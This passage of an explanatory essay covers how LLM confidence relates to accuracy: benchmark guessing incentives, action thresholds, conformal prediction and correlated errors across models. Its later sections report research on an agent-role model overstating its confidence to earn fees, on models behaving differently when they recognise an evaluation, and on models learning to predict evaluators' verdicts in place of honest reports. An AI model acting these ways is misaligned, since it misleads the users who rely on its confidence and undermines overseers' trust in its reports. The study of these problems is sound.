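| Artificial Analysis' overall index, at Gemini 4 Carbon's level | 58% |
| Nine points off for a wrong answer | 90% |

The SimpleQA figure is surprisingly low for a test that was supposed to reward knowing when not to answer. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on those answered, which works out as

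2 × right / (all questions + questions answered)

Answering one more question raises this combined score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For o1-preview, which scored 44.8%, the threshold is about 22%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

Artificial Analysis has changed its own incentives. When it launched its factual test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring without penalties encourages models "(and the labs training them)" to attempt every question. Its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October. If c is a model's accuracy and h its guessing rate, one more answer raises the index when its chance of being right is above

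1 / (3 − 2c − h)

For Carbon, with c = 0.58 and h = 0.11, this gives 58%. For Claude Fable 5.2 it gives more than 100%, so replacing a refusal with an answer certain to be right would still slightly lower its index score. This is the same oddity as before, in which each new right answer reduces the number of questions that the wrong answers are divided by.

Good evidence supports the first part of the argument, that common tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Tan and colleagues' experiments also show that rewards can change how readily a model gives up on a question.

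The link between public scoring and guessing is hard to establish because developers don't publish how test scores influence their training. Public scoring may push every developer toward models that guess, but it can't explain the differences between companies. They all compete on much the same tests, yet Google's recent models guess far less than OpenAI's.

The errors begin in pretraining, before grading plays a role. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For example, no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, and grading affects whether the model learns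 to do so.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, but only if it knew. It answered all three times it was asked, giving a different wrong date each time. Comparing those answers would have shown that the model didn't know.

### Equally capable models that behave differently

In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the overall index with a guessing rate of 11%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 with a rate of 50%. On an earlier version of the index, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53, with guessing rates of 15% and 51% respectively. Jackson and colleagues had found in 2025 that overall ability did not reliably predict a low guessing rate.

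This is evidence against the idea that models automatically start to act on estimates of their own reliability as they become more capable. Opus may well have an internal estimate as good as Carbon's, but if so, its training didn't lead it to use that estimate in the same way. The differences are easy to explain if calibration is a fitted artifact, because refusals would then depend on what each developer rewarded. The large change between two OpenAI releases also fits this explanation.

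But anyone who reads calibration as a statistical artifact has to explain why the Gemini models' refusals are so accurate. A fixed habit of declining a certain share of questions couldn't produce that accuracy. Carbon knew more than Argon and also answered more questions, about 63 in 100 compared with 50. Per 100 questions, right answers rose by 10 and wrong ones by only about 2.5, so the boundary between answering and declining moved roughly in step with what the model knew.

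Tracking would produce this behavior, but we would also see it if Google had fitted Carbon's refusals to a new record of its right and wrong answers before releasing it. A general skill at judging difficulty could also explain much of it, if both models mostly declined obscure questions and Carbon was better at recognizing which ones it could now attempt.

Comparing the models question by question would narrow this down. The most informative questions are those most other models get right but Carbon would get wrong if forced to answer. If Carbon declined these as readily as questions every model misses, its refusals would reflect gaps in its own knowledge. If it usually attempted them, it would be judging how hard a question is for models in general.

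## Relying on AI confidence in new high-stakes situations

People have to decide whether to act on a model's answer before researchers know why its confidence matches its accuracy. The decision depends on how much good a right answer would do, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how likely the answer is to be right. The tracking and artifact readings differ only on that likelihood.

### The threshold for acting

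Suppose that acting on a right answer gains G, compared with not acting, and that acting on a wrong one loses L. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold for acting on an AI's answer is 90% confidence. The same threshold applies to answering a test question that gives one point for a right answer and takes off nine for a wrong one.

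"Not acting" usually means getting the job done some other way, and both G and L depend on how good that alternative is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes a user who can either pay an AI agent to do a task or do it herself. Say the task is worth 100 to her, the agent charges 10, and she would pay 20 to avoid the effort of doing it herself. Doing it herself leaves her with 80. Delegating leaves her with 90 if the agent succeeds and −10 if it fails, so she stands to gain 10 or lose 90, and her threshold is 90%. If she would pay 60 to avoid the effort, her threshold would be only 50%. A hospital with a specialist available should therefore set a higher threshold for relying on a model than a remote clinic without one.

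Suppose the threshold for acting is 90% and a model states 95% confidence in an unfamiliar kind of case. The user should act if the model's confidence tracks its reliability. But if the confidence is an artifact, the 95% is uninformative here, and she should rely instead on the model's accuracy for cases of that kind, say 60%, and not act. If acting gains G = 1 when the model is right and loses L = 9 when it is wrong, she gains 0.5 on average by acting at 95% reliability and loses 3 on average at 60%.

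A user who gives tracking a credence of c should act if

0.95c + 0.60(1 − c) > 0.90

which requires c to be above 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. In general, with threshold t, stated confidence s and fallback accuracy a, she needs a credence above (t − a)/(s − a).

| Stated confidence | Accuracy if an artifact | Cost of an error, relative to the gain | Threshold | Credence in tracking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
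| 95% | 60% | 9 | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 60% | 9 | 90% | 77% |
| 95% | 80% | 9 | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 30% | 9 | 90% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 95% | 60% | 1 | 50% | None: act either way |
| 95% | 60% | 99 | 99% | No credence is enough |

The same sum can include intermediate positions. A model with only a general skill at judging difficulty might be right 80% of the time in this case. A user who assigns 80% probability to tracking, 10% to this general skill and 10% to the artifact reading would put the probability that the model is right at 0.76 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.90, exactly the threshold.

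Few people could justify 86% credence in tracking on the evidence so far, but checking a handful of similar cases with known answers can quickly change a user's credence. Suppose she starts at 50% and checks four cases on which the model stated 95% confidence. The chance that all four answers are right is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, under tracking and 0.60⁴, or 0.13, under the artifact reading. Four right answers would therefore raise her credence to 86%, just enough to act. One wrong answer among the four would lower it to 33%.

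Suppose a user checks a model's confidence against four past cases. A statistical artifact that happened to fit those cases would also pass the check. That doesn't matter for her decision if the next case resembles the four, but in a truly new situation she has no similar cases to check.

### What different uses require

Some uses don't require a confidence threshold. If a reviewer has time to check 200 of 1,000 AI-written reports, the model's confidence scores only have to rank the bad ones near the bottom. The ranking would be the same if every score were 30 points too high, so this use requires discrimination but not calibration.

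*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about pictures. It found that the model's average confidence on 2,000 questions was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. The paper attributes this gap partly to computing confidence from the token probabilities of very short answers. A rule that accepted every answer with confidence above 90% would have accepted all 888 mistakes.

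When a decision depends on a fixed confidence threshold, the model needs to be well calibrated near that threshold. For example, an insurer that pays claims automatically when a model is at least 90% confident doesn't need the model to be calibrated at 40%. But checking only the average accuracy above 90% isn't enough, because many easy claims at 99% confidence can hide a group at 91% that the model judges correctly only 80% of the time.

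Acting alone on rare cases is the most demanding use, because the model must be calibrated where data are scarcest. Suppose a vendor says that a model is more than 99% reliable on a certain type of case. If its true accuracy were only 99%, it would get n cases in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A buyer who wants 95% assurance therefore needs 299 labeled cases with no errors, or 473 with one error. For a claim of 90%, 29 cases with no errors are enough. The number of error-free cases needed is roughly three divided by the tolerable error rate, so it grows as higher stakes lower that rate.

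The test is also hard to pass. A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. If the relevant kind of case comes up once in a thousand, finding 299 of them requires going through about 299,000 cases. The 299 cases also need to be independent, and questions from one narrow subject may not be.

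### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is to grade some cases from the new setting and refit the model's confidences to them. This assumes that future cases will resemble the sample and that the model still tends to give higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. A small sample also makes the refit imprecise. If 100 graded answers are split by confidence into five groups of 20, an accuracy of 90% within a group has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell 90% from 95%.

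Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers with a guarantee, rather than an estimate, that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In a common version, an engineer uses labeled cases to find a cutoff that about 90% of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers reach. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, as long as the new case and the labeled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

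Very small changes can break that assumption. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and varied only the numerical precision (three levels) and temperature (four levels). In one of these twelve settings on MMLU-Pro, with a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the cutoff came from the same setting. With cutoffs from the other settings, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

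Suppose, for example, that the cutoff is 15% and the model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the set includes both. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probabilities become 94% and 6%. The set now excludes the second answer, even if it is correct. Doula and Mühlhäuser's safest repair is to find a cutoff for each setting on a list and use the most lenient one. This makes the sets larger and protects only against the settings on the list.

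*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with new subjects by giving more weight to labeled questions that resemble the new ones. In tests on MMLU, its prediction sets included the right answer more reliably than the standard method's. Like all reweighting, it needs something in the old data that resembles the new case. The coverage guarantee also applies only on average across cases. If 1% of cases are of a rare kind and the sets miss the right answer in every one of them, 90.9% coverage elsewhere still gives 90% overall.

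People who let a model decide when to abstain assume that it declines the right questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) used 3,000 questions that models had little or no way to answer, such as questions about events after their training. Across the 14 systems it compared, restraint on these questions had no detectable association with calibration, although a sample this small could miss a moderate one. A model that declines impossible questions may therefore still be overconfident about difficult ones.

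*Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning before they chose whether to answer a problem or hand it to a tool. Across 18 experiments, the median difference in how often they handed it over was 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could have solved that problem alone. If one sentence can affect the decision that much, the wording of a user's request might too.

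If a user relies on a separate system to predict whether a model's answers are correct, she would have to ask whether that predictor's accuracy carries over to new situations, just as she would with the original model. The predictor trained on many models ranked answers well on new questions, but its probabilities needed refitting. Errors that models share are harder to catch. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a detector trained to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones.

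### Several models with shared errors

Asking several models seems safer, and it would be if they failed independently. Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that two models are both wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take two models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. With independent errors, both are wrong 1% of the time, and an answer they agree on is 98.8% likely to be right. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time, and the figure is 95.8%. Agreement still helps, enough for a threshold of 90% but not for one of 99%.

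Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one kind of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

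k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Because the judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, barely above the threshold in the running example. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

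The pattern also appears in law, where mistakes can have serious consequences. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

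No method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. Even with 330 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so a user would again need a large sample to estimate precisely how often all the models fail together. Better models may still fail together, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

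Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly doesn't make that answer safe to rely on. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on about three-quarters of the graduate-level science questions. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

### Better self-estimates or external checks

Some researchers conclude that developers should train models to judge themselves better. Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary tests should state a confidence target t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. That penalty equals L/G, so a user could in principle tell a model her stakes and have it answer only when answering is worthwhile. They call this behavioral calibration, and testers could check for it by comparing error rates at different targets. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in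 LLM Evaluation* recommends that developers measure calibration for every model, and found that none of the model reports it examined included such measurements.

The best argument for this view is that the model's own estimate is available even for the first question of its kind, when nobody has labeled cases. Wu and colleagues at ByteDance have some evidence that training can improve that estimate in a new subject. After training on math alone, their small model's AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Giving every answer the same low confidence couldn't have produced that gain. But its calibration error only fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Since it answered just 6% of the questions correctly, its average confidence must have been around 50%. Its confidence scores would help a reviewer sort answers but would badly mislead anyone who used them to decide whether to act.

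Others regard stated confidence as just more text and would rely only on outside checks. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* proposes having language models translate between people and separate quantitative models, which would make the predictions and abstain when evidence is thin. All three of its authors are affiliated with a company that builds such systems, and two work only there. US banking guidance offers a precedent for outside checks, since it already calls for independent validation of models and comparison of their predictions with outcomes.

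External checks are a sounder basis than a model's self-estimate for acting on a confidence threshold, because they measure the accuracy that the decision depends on. In a new situation, however, they lack data, as every other method does. The quantitative models in this proposal would come with conformal guarantees, but these also depend on new cases resembling old ones. A self-estimate that only ranks answers can still show which new cases to check first, and this seems to be the strongest reason to train it.

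### Honest reporting when incentives change

Even a model with a good estimate of its chance of success might report something else. Arghal and colleagues tested this by having a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. They told the model its true chance of success each time, so it had nothing to estimate. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

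They also prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation. A skeptical user can't fully correct for this because she can't tell which reports are true. If half the tasks are easy, then when this model reports high confidence, the task is easy only 64% of the time.

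On real math questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right, the game doubled its overconfidence, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time when the researchers simply asked for the model's confidence, and 74.0% of the time in the game. If a right answer gains one unit and an error loses nine, acting on those answers loses an average of 0.32 units per case with plain questions and 1.60 in the game. Someone who had measured the model's calibration with plain questions would have underestimated the loss in the game by a factor of five.

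Deployed models don't usually earn fees, and this one was responding to a payoff written into its role. But training on users' approval could reward confident answers in a similar way. Incentives can also improve reporting when they depend on being right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, models bet play money on their answers. About 99% of the largest bets were correct, while small bets were much less reliable. Models lost play money when they were wrong, much as a proper scoring rule penalizes confident errors, whereas the fee in the other experiment did not depend on the outcome.

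Context alone might change the confidence a model reports. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that results may not carry over to real use if models recognize an evaluation and behave differently because of it. This problem is worse for high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet deploy models on many of them, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

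Alignment researchers have studied a related problem since 2021, when Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named it "eliciting latent knowledge". The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even on questions its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which engineers train a model to say whether code is correct, and every label they provide is right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineers would say. Both policies earn the same reward until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice.

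Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators make mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model ends up predicting the evaluators. They also prove that if the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or one that predicts the evaluators, provided that it doesn't favor one over the other when both do equally well. The second result shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is, and real training may well favor one of the two.

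The reward in calibration training depends on a grader's verdict, so a model may learn to predict that verdict instead of whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model estimates that a program has a 70% chance of being correct and a 97% chance of passing review. If it had learned to predict the verdict, it would state 97%, and a user who requires at least 90% confidence would act on it. On questions that graders can judge reliably, the two probabilities are the same, so even an excellent calibration score on those questions wouldn't show which one the model reports.

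The proofs cover only training that depends on a model's behavior, so they don't rule out methods that examine its internals. Honesty requires a model to report what it takes to be true, even if it is mistaken, so the self-approval signal that Lu found could be more useful for checking honesty than it was for predicting correctness. Researchers could collect programs that passed review and later failed, and compare the model's stated confidence with that signal. High confidence with low self-approval would suggest that the model was predicting the reviewers' verdict. If both were high, the model had probably missed the bug too.
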